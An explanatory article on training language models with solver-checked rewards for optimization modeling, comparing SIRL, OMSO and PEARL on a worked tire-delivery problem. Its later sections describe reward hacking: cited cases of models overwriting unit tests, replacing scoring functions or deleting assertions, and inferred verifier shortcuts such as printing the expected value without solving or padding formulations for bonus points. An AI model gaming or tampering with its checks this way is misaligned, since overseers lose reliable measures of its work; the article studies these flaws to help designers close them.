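# Solvers and Compilers as Reward Signals for Training Language Models, and How Models Exploit Them

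## The training loop and the terms it needs

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a language model by scoring its responses with a program and making high-scoring responses more likely. The program usually relies on an external tool. A solver finds the best solution to an optimization problem that the model has written down, a compiler builds code so that tests can run on it, and a proof checker checks each step of a formal proof. *Tulu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) introduced the name. The older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, scores responses with a reward model, a second neural network that learns from people's choices between pairs of responses. *Tulu 3* kept that method's objective but replaced the reward model with a verification function, which gives a fixed reward if a response passes and nothing if it fails. *Checking the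 Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, described RLVR as the basis of most open reasoning models.

Checking responses with a tool is appealing largely because it costs less than human grading. *DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang et al., 2024) sampled 64 responses to each question from a pool of about 144,000 questions, so a single pass over the pool produces about 9.2 million responses. It scored them with a learned reward model. Human graders could hardly keep up with that volume, but a tool can, and apart from time-outs it gives the same verdict whenever it receives the same response. Nobody has to label individual responses, because any number of attempts at a problem can be checked against one stored answer.

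The reward in RLVR depends on a tool such as a compiler or proof checker, on what the designers ask the tool to check, and on the code around it. Gupta and Joshi cite a survey by Srivastava and Aggarwal that presents RLVR as effectively free of reward hacking, the exploitation of flaws in a reward, on the grounds that a model cannot trick the tool. That is mostly fair as a claim about the tool alone, but it leaves out the choice of what to check and the surrounding code.

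### A problem for a solver

One example of what such a tool works on is a small problem from NL4OPT, a benchmark of optimization problems in plain English. *Solver-Informed RL* (Chen, Xia and colleagues, 2025), the paper that introduced the solver-based training method SIRL, includes the problem and a model's full response in its appendix.

A company must deliver at least 200 large tires to remote sites. A cargo plane carries 10 tires and costs $1,000 per trip, while a truck carries 6 and costs $700. The company has $22,000 to spend. Most of the sites lack a proper airport, so plane trips cannot outnumber truck trips. The company wants to make as few trips as possible.

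A formulation puts this text into mathematics. Its variables are the quantities to decide, x plane trips and y truck trips. Its objective is the quantity to minimize or maximize, and its constraints are the conditions that any plan must meet:

```
minimize    x + y
subject to  10x + 6y ≥ 200          (tires)
            1000x + 700y ≤ 22000    (budget)
            x ≤ y                   (planes against trucks)
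            x, y ≥ 0, whole numbers
```

The requirement that values be whole numbers is called integrality. A solver such as Gurobi, COPT or OR-Tools takes the formulation, typically as a short Python program, and returns a best solution and the value of the objective at that solution, called the optimal value. For the tire problem, the optimal value is 26 trips.

| Planes | Trucks | Trips | Tires | Cost | Verdict |
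|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5 | 12.5 | 25 | 200 | $21,250 | not whole numbers |
| 12 | 13 | 25 | 198 | $21,100 | too few tires |
| 10 | 16 | 26 | 196 | $21,200 | too few tires |
| 11 | 15 | 26 | 200 | $21,500 | optimal |
| 12 | 14 | 26 | 204 | $21,800 | optimal |
| 13 | 13 | 26 | 208 | $22,100 | over budget |

Twenty-five trips are too few, because planes can make at most 12 of them, and 12 plane trips plus 13 truck trips carry only 198 tires. With 26 trips, two plans meet every condition, so the problem has one optimal value and two optimal solutions.

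The answer in this case depends on requiring whole numbers of trips. Allowing fractions gives 12.5 trips of each kind and an optimal value of 25. The response that Chen and colleagues print omits this requirement from its written formulation, but this does not change the optimal value because the solver works from the Gurobi code, which declares both variables as integers. The code also prints the number of trips as a "Total cost" in dollars, which does not affect the optimal value either.

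### One training step

To train on the tire problem, the designers use its text as a prompt and store the optimal value, 26, as the label, which is the reference answer for later comparison. Researchers call the model being trained the policy because it is in effect a rule that assigns a probability to each possible response.

At the start of each step, the training program draws a prompt and samples several responses to it from the policy. Sampling is random, so the responses differ. One may contain the formulation above, another may omit the integrality constraints, and a third may contain code that crashes.

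Each response then goes to the verifier, a program that finds the code in the text, runs it with the solver, reads the optimal value from the output and compares it with the label. The result of this comparison is the reward, a number. "Verifier" refers to this whole process, including the solver, and errors can enter at any step. Gupta and Joshi identify four sources of error: wrong or incomplete labels, answer extraction and its settings, the checker or test suite, and any access that lets the policy alter the verifier or its surroundings. When the response is a program or a proof, the verifier checks it against a specification, which may be a test suite, a formal statement or a set of conditions.

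Each step ends with the update, in which the training algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters to make high-reward responses more probable and low-reward responses less probable. Most recipes limit this change. Lambert and colleagues, for example, maximize the reward minus a penalty of β times the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of a reference copy of the model. The next step begins with new responses from the updated policy.

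The thesis *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) notes that verifier rewards are sparse and often arrive only once a whole candidate is complete. A response of several hundred words and thirty lines of code gets a single number, which doesn't indicate which lines were responsible for it.

### Group-relative advantage

The algorithm still has to decide how strongly to push each response up or down. An earlier standard method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains a second network to predict the reward and uses the prediction as a baseline. Shao and colleagues removed that network. Their method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares each response with the other responses to the same prompt. The advantage of response i, the number that sets the direction and strength of its push, is

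```
advantage of i = (reward of i − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group
```

Suppose a verifier pays one point when the code runs and a second point when the optimal value matches the label. The policy produces eight responses to the tire problem. All eight run, two of them return 26, and six return 25 because they lack integrality. The rewards are 2, 2 and six times 1. Their mean is 1.25 and their standard deviation 0.433, so each of the two matching responses gets an advantage of (2 − 1.25) / 0.433 = +1.73, and each of the others gets (1 − 1.25) / 0.433 = −0.58. (An implementation that divides by seven instead of eight when it computes the standard deviation gets +1.62 and −0.54.)

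Suppose one of the two matching responses has the correct formulation and the other reaches 26 with a faulty one. Both received a reward of 2, so both get an advantage of +1.73, and the update reinforces the faulty response along with the correct one. GRPO also gives every token in a response the same advantage, including those in the faulty constraint.

In GRPO, a response's advantage depends only on how its reward differs from the others in its group. Lambert and colleagues, who used PPO, gave a correct response 10 points. With a pass-or-fail reward in GRPO, giving 1 point instead would produce the same advantages, because dividing by the group's standard deviation cancels the difference in scale. A correct response does get a larger advantage when fewer others in its group are correct. If only one of the eight responses matched the label, its advantage would be +2.65, compared with +0.38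 for each matching response if seven did. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains that the division therefore biases training toward questions that the policy answers correctly nearly always or hardly ever.

The model learns nothing from a unanimous group, one in which every attempt passes or every attempt fails, because every reward equals the mean. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, calculate how often this happens. If a policy passes a problem with probability p, a group of eight attempts is unanimous with probability p⁸ + (1 − p)⁸. This is under 1% when p is 0.5 and about 66% when p is 0.05. They put the average at 44% on Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems with recorded success rates.

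Each response has a direction in parameter space that makes it more likely. When a group contains both accepted and rejected responses, and their rewards are one point apart, as in the tire example, the update for the prompt is the average direction for the accepted responses minus the average for the rejected ones, multiplied by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. An accepted response with a faulty formulation counts as much in the first average as one with a correct formulation.

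Dr. GRPO, a common variant, leaves out the division, so the advantages in the example become +0.75 and −0.25. DAPO, another common variant, discards groups whose responses all receive the same reward. SIRL uses a different algorithm, REINFORCE++, which normalizes over a mini-batch of responses to many prompts. None of these methods distinguishes a correct response from a faulty one that receives the same reward.

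### Accepted errors and reward hacking

The intended task is what the designers want done. For the tire problem, they want a formulation that represents the company's situation, and the verifier checks one consequence of it, the number 26. An accepted error, or false positive, is a response that earns the reward although it fails the intended task. A false negative is a correct answer that the verifier rejects. Gupta and Joshi give the example of a verifier that compares text and so treats "1/2" and "0.5" as different. Similarly, if the label for the tire problem were the plan "12 planes, 14 trucks", the verifier would reject 11 planes and 15 trucks, an equally good plan, and GRPO would lower the probability of that response along with the wrong ones.

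Which responses count as errors depends on how the designers describe the task. If they want valid reasoning as well as a correct result, then a correct result reached through flawed steps is also an accepted error, as Gupta and Joshi note. Either way, the reward cannot reveal the error. Finding it requires an audit, which is an independent judgement of whether an accepted response does the intended task.

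In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) define the hacked share as the fraction of accepted responses that are errors. It is one half in the group of eight above. They point out that RLVR maximizes the probability that the verifier accepts a response, which does not depend on the hacked share. Suppose the verifier accepts 40 of 100 responses early in training, all of them correct, and later accepts 60 of 100, half of them errors. The average reward has risen from 0.4 to 0.6, while the number of correct responses has fallen from 40 to 30.

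This combination of a rising trained reward and falling performance on the intended task is called reward hacking. Accepted errors alone are not enough to count as reward hacking. If the verifier had later accepted 80 responses, 20 of them wrong, the share of accepted responses that were wrong would have risen from zero to a quarter, but the number of correct responses would also have risen, from 40 to 60.

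The definition goes back to *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022). The paper compares a true reward with a proxy, the reward used in its place during training, and calls the pair hackable if the two rewards rank any two policies in opposite order. In its example, a robot should clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and the true reward gives one point for each. If the proxy gives a point only for the attic, cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, although the true reward ranks them the other way round. A proxy that gives points for the attic and the bedroom but none for the kitchen is not hackable here, because it never reverses a true ranking.

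Skalse and colleagues prove that when all policies that act partly by chance are allowed, a pair of rewards is unhackable only if both rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value. Language models do act partly by chance, so the result suggests that a verifier that checks only part of a task will nearly always leave room for hacking. The result does not show how likely a given training run is to end in hacking, and Skalse and colleagues call their definition of hackability conservative.

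Exploitation takes two forms, which *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) calls tampering and gaming. Tampering interferes with the process that computes the reward. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) lists the usual forms in coding tasks: models overwrite unit tests, replace scoring functions while the program runs, delete assertions or force the program to stop early. In the tire problem, code that replaced the verifier's comparison with one that always reports a match would be tampering.

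Gaming means passing the check as written while missing its purpose, without tampering with the machinery that runs it. Helff and colleagues studied puzzles in which a model sees trains with their cars and directions and has to find the rule that sets the direction, such as "trains with a red car go east". Some models instead listed each train's direction. The verifier tested only whether the answer gave the right directions for those trains, so the list passed. If a tire verifier reads only the printed number, a script that prints 26 without any formulation would game it, and so would a formulation that lacks a constraint but happens to reach 26.

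Gaming and tampering call for different repairs. To prevent gaming, designers have to make the check measure the task more accurately. Leike and colleagues observe that tampering bypasses the check, so a more accurate check may not help, and designers may instead need to protect the software and hardware that produce the reward. Skalse and colleagues call the distinction "somewhat imprecise", because a reward could in principle penalize the effects of tampering. For example, a program that exits with a success code before its tests run is hard to classify, because it prevents the tests from running without altering any file.

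## Turning a solver run into a reward

In outline, a verifier for problems like the tire example takes five lines:

```
code          = extract_code(response)
result        = run(code, time_limit, memory_limit)
status, value = read(result)
match         = status is acceptable and value is close enough to the label
reward        = format points + points for running + points for a match
```

Extraction works only if the policy marks its code the same way every time. Designers therefore specify an output format in the prompt, usually one pair of tags around the reasoning and another around the code, and a parser extracts the text between the code tags. If a tag is missing, the verifier has nothing to run, even if the program is good.

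The program runs in a sandbox, an isolated process that cannot interfere with the rest of the machine. The sandbox needs time and memory limits because a policy sometimes writes endless loops, or formulations that would take a solver hours, and the update can't start until every response in the batch has a reward.

When the solver stops, it reports a status and any value it has found. "Optimal" means that no better solution exists, "infeasible" that no solution meets all the constraints, and "unbounded" that the objective can improve without limit. The verifier compares the value with the label, allowing a small tolerance because solvers work with rounded numbers and may return 25.9999999 instead of 26. Finally, it adds up the points.

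Published systems differ at nearly every step of this procedure. SIRL and a newer method, OMSO, differ most clearly on whether to give any points to code that runs but returns a wrong answer.

### Points for code that runs

SIRL prompts the model for reasoning, a written formulation and Gurobi code, each in its own tags. Chen and colleagues give 0.5 points if all the tags appear in the right order, 1 point if the code runs, and 2 points if the value it returns is within 0.01 of the label. For the tire problem, a correct response scores 3.5 points, a program that omits the integer requirement and returns 25 scores 1.5, and a program that crashes scores 0.5.

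In a second stage of training, a correct response can earn one more point for using advanced modeling techniques. The verifier detects these in an LP file, a plain-text copy of the model that the solver can export. For the tire problem, the file would look roughly like this:

```
Minimize
  x + y
Subject To
  tires:   10 x + 6 y >= 200
  budget:  1000 x + 700 y <= 22000
  mix:     x - y <= 0
Generals
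  x y
End
```

The "Generals" section of the LP file lists the integer variables. The file records the model that the solver received, which may differ from the response's written formulation. For example, the written formulation in the printed SIRL response omits integrality, but the LP file would still list x and y as integers. A short script can read such a file to count variables of each type or look for nonlinear terms, without interpreting the policy's Python.

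The bonus rewards nonlinear formulations, binary variables (which can only be 0 or 1) and the Big-M method, which uses a binary variable to switch a constraint on or off. In one of the paper's examples, a factory has to make 2,000 units on up to four devices. Device A costs 1,000 yuan to set up and can make at most 900 units. If x is the number of units made on A, and the binary variable y is 1 when the factory sets A up and 0 otherwise, the constraint x ≤ 900y prevents the factory from making units on A without paying the set-up cost.

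Under this formula, the verifier checks only whether such a technique is present, not whether the problem needs it. In the second stage, a plain, correct tire formulation would earn 3.5 points, while one with an unnecessary binary variable would earn 4.5. Chen and colleagues tested the bonus by training with each stage's reward alone. The model trained with the bonus from the start scored 31.1% on OptMATH, a benchmark of 193 hard problems, and 92.2% on the simpler NL4OPT problems. Training without the bonus gave 26.9% and 96.7%, and the two-stage version gave 29.0% and 96.3%. On the three other test sets, the two-stage version beat the better of the two alternatives by 1.7 to 5.0 percentage points.

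SIRL also applies the KL penalty, which normally covers every token, only to the formulation and the code. Chen and colleagues call this Partial KL. They drop the penalty for the reasoning so that the policy can explore different ways of understanding a problem, and keep it for the rest because exploring different ways of writing Gurobi calls mostly produces errors.

Their ablation, from the version of the paper that covers only a 7-billion-parameter model, compares three settings on OptMATH:

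| KL penalty | Code runs | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| On formulation and code | 88.1% | 29.0% |
| On everything | 89.1% | 26.9% |
| None | 72.5% | 27.5% |

The code ran on 170 of 193 problems with the partial penalty and on 140 without any penalty. The number of correct answers was similar, at 56 with the penalty and 53 without. The penalty clearly helps the model write code that runs, but the evidence that it improves formulations is weak. In the factory problem, for example, the model trained without the penalty multiplied each set-up cost by the expression `x[i] > 0`. This is a natural way to write the idea, but Gurobi's Python interface rejects it with an error.

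Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, without worked solutions. They used 10,000 problems, with eight responses to each, on a single machine with eight H100 processors. The resulting model averaged 62.1% over five test sets: NL4OPT, the Easy and Complex parts of MAMO (high-school and undergraduate problems), IndustryOR (100 industrial cases) and OptMATH. DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters, averaged 61.0%. The one-point lead means little, because the figures for rival models came from other papers and Chen and colleagues had corrected some of the test questions. It is more notable that such a small model did about as well as DeepSeek-V3. For the published version of the paper, they trained a 32-billion-parameter model that beat DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's o3 on most of the benchmarks.

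### Points for the answer alone

*Learning to Model Optimization Problems from Solver Outcomes* (Guan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gives a program no points just for running. Its method, OMSO, first circulated under the title *Execution-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Optimization Modeling*. A response has one block for reasoning and one for code. Each of the four opening and closing tags earns 0.125 points if it occurs exactly once, and putting the blocks in the right order earns another 0.5. A correct answer earns 1 point, so the maximum is 2. A correctly formatted response therefore gets 1 point whether its program crashes or returns the wrong answer of 25 for the tire problem.

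The separate points for tags matter mainly early in training, when many responses are malformed and one with three correct tags should score above one with none. In Guan and colleagues' training curves, the format reward levels off early while the answer reward keeps rising. GRPO shifts training toward the answer automatically, because once every response in a group has the full format score, the format points no longer distinguish the responses and only the answer affects the advantages.

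The sandbox allows 10 seconds and 2 gigabytes of memory. Guan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on four A800 processors for one pass over 3,000 problems, using groups of eight responses and a small KL penalty. They compared the trained model with ORLM, which trains a model to imitate complete worked solutions, including the formulation and the code (process supervision). They retrained ORLM from the same base model to make the comparison fair.

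| Test set | Untrained | ORLM | OMSO |
|---|---|---|---|
| OptiBench | 41.19 | 60.96 | 62.95 |
| NL4OPT | 55.10 | 84.89 | 84.08 |
| MAMO Easy | 65.95 | 88.34 | 88.19 |
| MAMO Complex | 28.43 | 35.71 | 36.19 |
| IndustryOR | 21.00 | 27.00 | 31.00 |
| Average | 42.33 | 59.38 | 60.48 |

OMSO leads ORLM by 1.1 points on average, but 0.8 of that comes from IndustryOR, the smallest of the sets, so the two methods are about equal. That is still a good result for OMSO, because its training used only problems and final values, which cost much less than worked solutions.

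The rise from 42.33 to 60.48 needs more caution. In a separate ablation, Guan and colleagues tested the models with and without the reasoning block. The untrained model averaged 56.6 on the same five sets when it reasoned before writing code, and the paper does not explain why this is so far above 42.33. From that baseline, reinforcement learning added about four points. Much of the larger gain may therefore come from getting the model to answer in a suitable form, which a better prompt could also do.

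An outcome-only reward makes changing solvers simple. Designers replace the solver's name in the prompt and the software that runs the code, while the problems, labels and reward formula stay the same. Guan and colleagues tested their Gurobi-trained model with OR-Tools, Google's open-source optimization software, without further training. It averaged 52.6 over the five sets, compared with 38.5 for the untrained model. ORLM fell to 3.2 because it had learned to reproduce Gurobi programs. Training from scratch with OR-Tools gave an average of 51.9, no better than the transferred model. On MAMO Complex, that training lowered the score from the untrained model's 18.48 to 16.11.

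Training a model to use COPT, a commercial solver that rarely appears in language models' training text, required a different start. The untrained model scored zero on every set, so in nearly every group, all the attempts would have earned the same reward for the answer. Guan and colleagues therefore had a language model translate 100 Gurobi programs into COPT programs, kept only the translations that returned the right value, and first trained the model to imitate them. Those 100 examples raised the average from zero to 56.8, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 60.8.

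Guan and colleagues take the OR-Tools result as a sign that models learn mathematical structure from outcome rewards, but learn the habits of one programming interface from worked solutions. However, an outcome reward alone does not guarantee that a skill carries over to a new interface. SIRL was also trained with outcome rewards, and *PEARL* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested its released 7-billion-parameter model on eight benchmarks. The model averaged 66.84% with its native Gurobi interface and 36.81% with Pyomo, a Python library that can pass an optimization model to many different solvers. On MAMO Complex, its score fell from 79.28% to 2.70%.

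PEARL changes how the model responds more than how it is rewarded. The policy has up to eight turns to run code, read the output and revise its work. A separate scorer then runs the final program and compares its value with the label, which the policy never sees. The reward is 0.1 points if the response contains the tags that surround tool output, 0.2 if the parser can extract the final code, and 1 if the value matches. Starting from Qwen3-4B, Lu and colleagues reached an average of 69.71%. The untrained model scored 36.32% with the same tools, so tool access explains only part of the result.

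When SIRL was retrained on PEARL's data from the same base model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, it scored 57.22%, compared with 67.86% for PEARL. This suggests that learning to revise works better than writing everything in one go, although the comparison did not equalize computing time or tuning effort. PEARL's main runs used no KL penalty, yet crashes fell from 66.2% of failures before training to 14.3% after. A policy that can read its own error messages may need less of the protection that the penalty gave SIRL.

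### What partial credit does to training

Applied to the same four responses to the tire problem, the three formulas give these rewards, assuming that the PEARL policy runs no code before its final answer:

| Response | SIRL, first stage | OMSO | PEARL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct formulation, value 26 | 3.5 | 2 | 1.2 |
| No integrality, value 25 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Code crashes | 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 |
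| Closing tag after the code missing | 0 | 0.375 | 0 |

The case for SIRL's extra point is strongest on hard problems. If a policy solves a problem 5% of the time, about two thirds of its groups of eight responses contain no correct one. Under OMSO's reward, such a group provides no training signal once the format is right. Under SIRL's reward, it still trains the policy to prefer programs that run, and a program must run to be correct.

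SIRL's points can also reinforce wrong formulations. Suppose four of the same eight responses run and return wrong values, and the other four crash. With SIRL's points, GRPO would give the first four an advantage of +1 and the others −1. The update would then make the four wrong formulations more likely, along with whatever made their code run.

On some problems, the extra point for running can reward a policy for avoiding the full formulation. For example, a policy that always writes a simplified program that runs but returns the wrong value averages 1.5 points under SIRL's formula. Another policy attempts the full formulation, and its code runs 60% of the time and is correct 15% of the time, so it averages 0.5 + 0.6 + 2 × 0.15 = 1.4 points. The policy that is never right scores higher. OMSO's formula gives the two policies 1 and 1.15 points, so the second scores higher. Designers who want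 partial credit can reduce this risk by making the reward for running small compared with the reward for a correct answer, or by removing it once most programs run.

The algorithm determines how much the exact reward sizes matter. GRPO cancels differences in scale between groups. If two responses in a group run but are wrong and the other six crash, those two get the same advantage as two correct responses in a group where the other six run but are wrong. *GDPO*, a paper on training with several rewards, identifies this as a general problem with adding rewards before normalizing, because different combinations can produce identical advantages. SIRL avoids some of this because it uses REINFORCE++, which normalizes over responses to many problems, so a gap of two points stays larger than a gap of one.

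Designers can also give partial credit without running anything. *MURKA* (Xie, Hu and colleagues, 2025) divides the work among three models. An Extractor lists the variables, parameters, constraints and objective, a Solver (here a language model) writes code in the modeling language AMPL, and a Checker sends errors back for correction. Reinforcement learning trains only the Extractor. The abstract lists "execution fidelity" as part of the reward, but the published formulas score only text. They check the layout, whether constraints contain an operator and known variables, whether the objective uses numbers and declared names, and how closely the extracted names resemble a reference list.

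Such a reward is quick to compute and shows which part of a formulation is wrong, but it is weaker evidence than a solver run. The constraint formula appears to give 10x + 6y ≤ 200 as many points as 10x + 6y ≥ 200, although the first would allow the company to make zero trips. MURKA uses an external optimizer, Gurobi, to check the Solver's training examples and give the Checker feedback. Xie and colleagues report an average accuracy of 68.6% on eight benchmarks for a system built on an 8-billion-parameter model. But they drew the Solver's training problems from 20% of the test set, so the score may partly reflect problems the system had already seen.

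### Reading the result and comparing it with the label

OMSO's prompt tells the policy to print a fixed phrase followed by the optimal value, or "No Best Solution" if there is none. The phrase marks which number is the answer, since programs often print several. The published SIRL response to the tire problem prints plane trips, truck trips, total trips and a "Total cost", so a parser that took the first number would get the wrong one. Printed text also works with any solver, and it lets a program convert the result first, for example from thousands of dollars to dollars. But the policy's own code writes the text, so the number may not come from a solver.

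Lu and colleagues instead add a few lines, called the probe, to the end of the submitted program. The probe reads the objective value from the model object in Pyomo or Gurobi. A program that only prints 26 would get no reward, because it has no model for the probe to read. This method gives the policy less freedom, since it has to build its model in a form that the probe can find. The probe removes the easiest shortcut, but it runs in the same process as the policy's code, so that code could still tamper with the reading.

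The reward designer must also choose which solver statuses count. OMSO accepts a number only if the solver reports an optimal solution. PEARL accepts any value the probe can read, as long as the program exits without an error. A practical argument for PEARL's rule is that solvers often find the best solution to an integer problem early and spend most of their time proving that nothing better exists. If the program stops the solver before the proof is complete, a correct formulation can return the right value without an optimal status.

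The strict rule is safer, though. Pyomo computes an objective from its variables' current values. If a program sets x to 11 and y to 15 as starting values and its solver run then fails without raising an error, the probe could still get a value of 26. PEARL prompts the policy to check for optimal termination before reading any values, but its scorer does not enforce this. A designer could get most of both benefits by requiring an optimal status and allowing enough time. PEARL allows 4 gigabytes and 120 seconds, twelve times as long as OMSO.

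OMSO can also use "infeasible" or "unbounded" as a label, and an answer then counts as correct if the solver returns the same status. This allows training on problems without a solution, but the check is weak because almost any formulation that contains a contradiction is infeasible. PEARL's training data contains only problems with numerical labels.

The tolerance is how far the solver's result can be from the label and still count as correct. SIRL uses an absolute tolerance of 0.01 in training, and PEARL uses 0.001. An absolute tolerance is easy to understand, but it is loose for small values and strict for large ones. If the label is 0.05, SIRL's rule accepts anything from 0.04 to 0.06, an error of up to 20%. If the label is 1,000,000, the rule may reject a correct formulation, because Gurobi by default stops on an integer problem once its solution is provably within 0.01% of the best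 possible, which at that size allows a difference of up to 100.

A relative tolerance scales with the label because the difference is divided by it, but this fails when the label is zero. OMSO computes both the absolute and relative errors and requires the smaller one to be below 0.0001. This amounts to a relative tolerance for labels above 1 and an absolute one for labels below 1, which handles both of the cases above.

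The tolerance in the final test often differs from the one in training. SIRL trains with a tolerance of 0.01, but its test requires a relative error below one in a million. If the correct value is 33.3333 and a program rounds it to 33.33, it earns the full reward in training and fails the test. OMSO's test is looser than its training reward. The test accepts an absolute or relative error of up to 0.05, so an answer of 25 to the tire problem, which is 3.8% too low, would earn no answer point in training but would count as correct in the test. A formulation that omits the integrality constraints often gives an answer within a few percent of the correct value, so a 5% tolerance accepts many such errors.

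### Where the labels come from

All these comparisons depend on a label that someone or something has to produce. There are only hundreds of textbook problems with trustworthy answers, and training uses thousands.

Chen and colleagues began with 686 cases from operations research textbooks and a list of 100 industrial settings. A language model combined them into new problems and made some of these harder, and a judge model removed any that were unrealistic or contradictory. To create reference answers for the new problems, the researchers prompted a model to write a formulation and a program in each of ten roles, such as "a meticulous optimization analyst and Python coder". If a program crashed or its optimization model was infeasible, the language model tried again.

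The next step is a vote among the ten results, which uses the optimal value and three features of the LP file: whether the model minimizes or maximizes, how many binary variables it has, and how many other integer variables it has. For each of these four, a response scores the square root of the number of responses that share its answer, including itself. The label is the optimal value of the response with the highest total.

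Suppose the ten roles answer the tire problem. Four forget integrality and return 25. Three are correct and return 26. The other three declare the two integer variables but make different mistakes and return three different values. All ten minimize and none uses binary variables, so those two features add √10 each to every total. Four responses return 25 and the same four have no integer variables, so each of them totals √4 + √4 + 2√10 = 10.32. Three responses return 26 and six have two integer variables, so each response with 26 totals √3 + √6 + 2√10 = 10.51. The label is therefore 26, whereas a vote on values alone would choose 25.

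The method works here because the roles make different mistakes. If six of the ten had omitted the integrality requirement, the extra features would have strengthened the wrong majority and the label would have been 25. This is a real risk because the roles have nearly synonymous descriptions and may all run on the same model.

Chen and colleagues tested the vote on benchmarks with known answers. With a 7-billion-parameter model on OptMATH, a single response was right 4.1% of the time, a vote among ten responses using values alone was right 9.8% of the time, and the vote with LP features was right 16.6% of the time. With a 32-billion-parameter model on IndustryOR, the figures were 23%, 34% and 36%. The extra features helped, but the winning answer was still wrong more than half the time on these hard problems. The training problems may well be easier, but the paper doesn't estimate how many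 training labels are wrong.

A later filtering step probably raises that number. Chen and colleagues removed easy problems, those on which a 32-billion-parameter model matched the label in at least eight of ten attempts. Problems with wrong labels tend to survive this filter because a capable model rarely matches a wrong value. If five of 100 labels were wrong and the filter removed 40 correctly labeled problems, the share of wrong labels would rise from 5% to 8.3%.

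For OMSO, Guan and colleagues took 3,000 problems from ORLM's training data, which come with reference programs. They ran each program, kept its optimal value as the label and discarded the program. This process is repeatable. Outcome supervision takes little effort here partly because someone had already written the 3,000 programs. The label is only as reliable as the program, and running a program does not show that it models the right problem. Guan and colleagues found and corrected several traveling-salesman problems in the MAMO Complex test data whose original programs had produced wrong answers.

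PEARL's labels received more human attention. Lu and colleagues took about 10,000 of its roughly 13,800 problems from public collections, cleaned them, and verified their reference values. Optimization experts gathered the other 3,800 from articles and websites, a language model reworded them, and experts checked the formulations before a solver confirmed the values. Training on the 3,800 alone gave an average of 67.61%, compared with 64.12% for the 10,000 public problems and 70.40% for both together. The smaller set may have done better because its labels were more reliable, but its problems also differed in subject and difficulty, and the experiment does not separate these causes.

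## Errors that a matching optimal value does not reveal

When a solver reports an optimal solution, it has shown that no other solution to the formulation it received is better. The solver never receives the problem's text, so it cannot detect a missing condition or a misread sentence. The label is the reward's only link between the formulation and the text, and it is a single number, so a faulty formulation with the same optimal value as the correct one gets the same reward.

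### Leaving one condition out of the tire problem

The tire problem is small enough that we can work out what happens when a response omits one condition but gets everything else right. In the table, "training" refers to the tolerances SIRL and OMSO use in training, and "test" refers to the 5% tolerance in OMSO's final test.

| Omitted condition | Optimal value | Plans the solver may return | Match in training | Match in test |
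|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26 | 11 planes and 15 trucks, or 12 and 14 | yes | yes |
| Budget of $22,000 | 26 | the same two, or 13 and 13 | yes | yes |
| Whole numbers | 25 | 12.5 and 12.5 | no | yes |
| No more planes than trucks | 20 | 20 and 0 | no | no |
| At least 200 tires | 0 | 0 and 0 | no | no |
| No negative numbers of trips | 26 | 11 and 15, or 12 and 14 | yes | yes |

A response that omits the budget constraint earns the full reward. Its formulation has three optimal plans, and the solver may return any of them. One is 13 planes and 13 trucks, which costs $22,100 and exceeds the budget. If the solver returns 11 planes and 15 trucks, the plan is within budget, but the formulation is still wrong. Solving again with changed data can expose such errors. The cheapest plan that meets the other conditions costs $21,500, so with a budget of $21,000 the correct formulation would be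 infeasible, while the faulty one would still give an optimal value of 26.

Unlike the other rows, the last row shows a harmless omission. The tire and budget conditions already force at least 8 plane trips, and the plane limit then forces at least 8 truck trips, so the shorter formulation allows exactly the same plans. A verifier that rejected every response with a missing condition would reject this correct one.

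Removing a constraint can only add plans, so the optimal value improves only if one of the added plans beats the best correct plan. Otherwise the value stays the same, and comparing values cannot catch the omission at any tolerance. In linear problems without whole-number requirements, dropping a constraint does not change the optimal value if the optimal plan leaves slack in it. This common shortcut fails here because the problem requires whole numbers. Both optimal plans use fewer planes than trucks, yet dropping the plane limit lowers the optimal value from 26 to 20.

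Constraints that are too strict can also go unnoticed, because the optimal value stays the same as long as one optimal plan remains feasible. If a response requires exactly 200 tires instead of at least 200, a plan with 11 planes and 15 trucks is still feasible, and the optimal value is still 26.

Chen and colleagues print one of the seed cases behind SIRL's training problems, and it includes constraints that do not affect the optimal value. A restaurant with 100 seats assigns seats in two periods. It must assign between 20 and 60 in the first period and between 30 and 70 in the second, and it gains 2 points per seat. The answer is 260, which is 2 × (60 + 70), so only the two maximums affect it. A response that left out both minimums and the 100-seat capacity would match the label, and its plan would also be correct for these numbers. Chen and colleagues do not report how many of their training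 problems contain constraints of this kind.

### Gaps in the published rewards and labels

Besides omitted constraints, a matching optimal value can hide wrong labels and written formulations that disagree with the code, both of which researchers have observed in published data and outputs. Three other problems are inferences from the published reward rules, not reported cases: code that prints an answer without computing it, tolerances that are too loose for very small values, and unnecessary binary variables that earn a bonus.

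Because OMSO reads a printed value, a policy could find 26 in its reasoning by trying a few plans and then print it. OMSO also requires an optimal status, but if the verifier takes that status from the solver's log, the policy could get it by solving any trivial model. PEARL's probe rules out printing alone, but it would still accept a model that minimizes a single variable z subject to z ≥ 26. These shortcuts work only when the policy can calculate the answer without a solver, so they matter less on large problems.

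In SIRL, the written formulation earns points only for having its tags in the right place. The solver runs the code, and nothing checks that the code matches the formulation. In the tire response that Chen and colleagues print, for example, the code requires whole numbers but the formulation does not.

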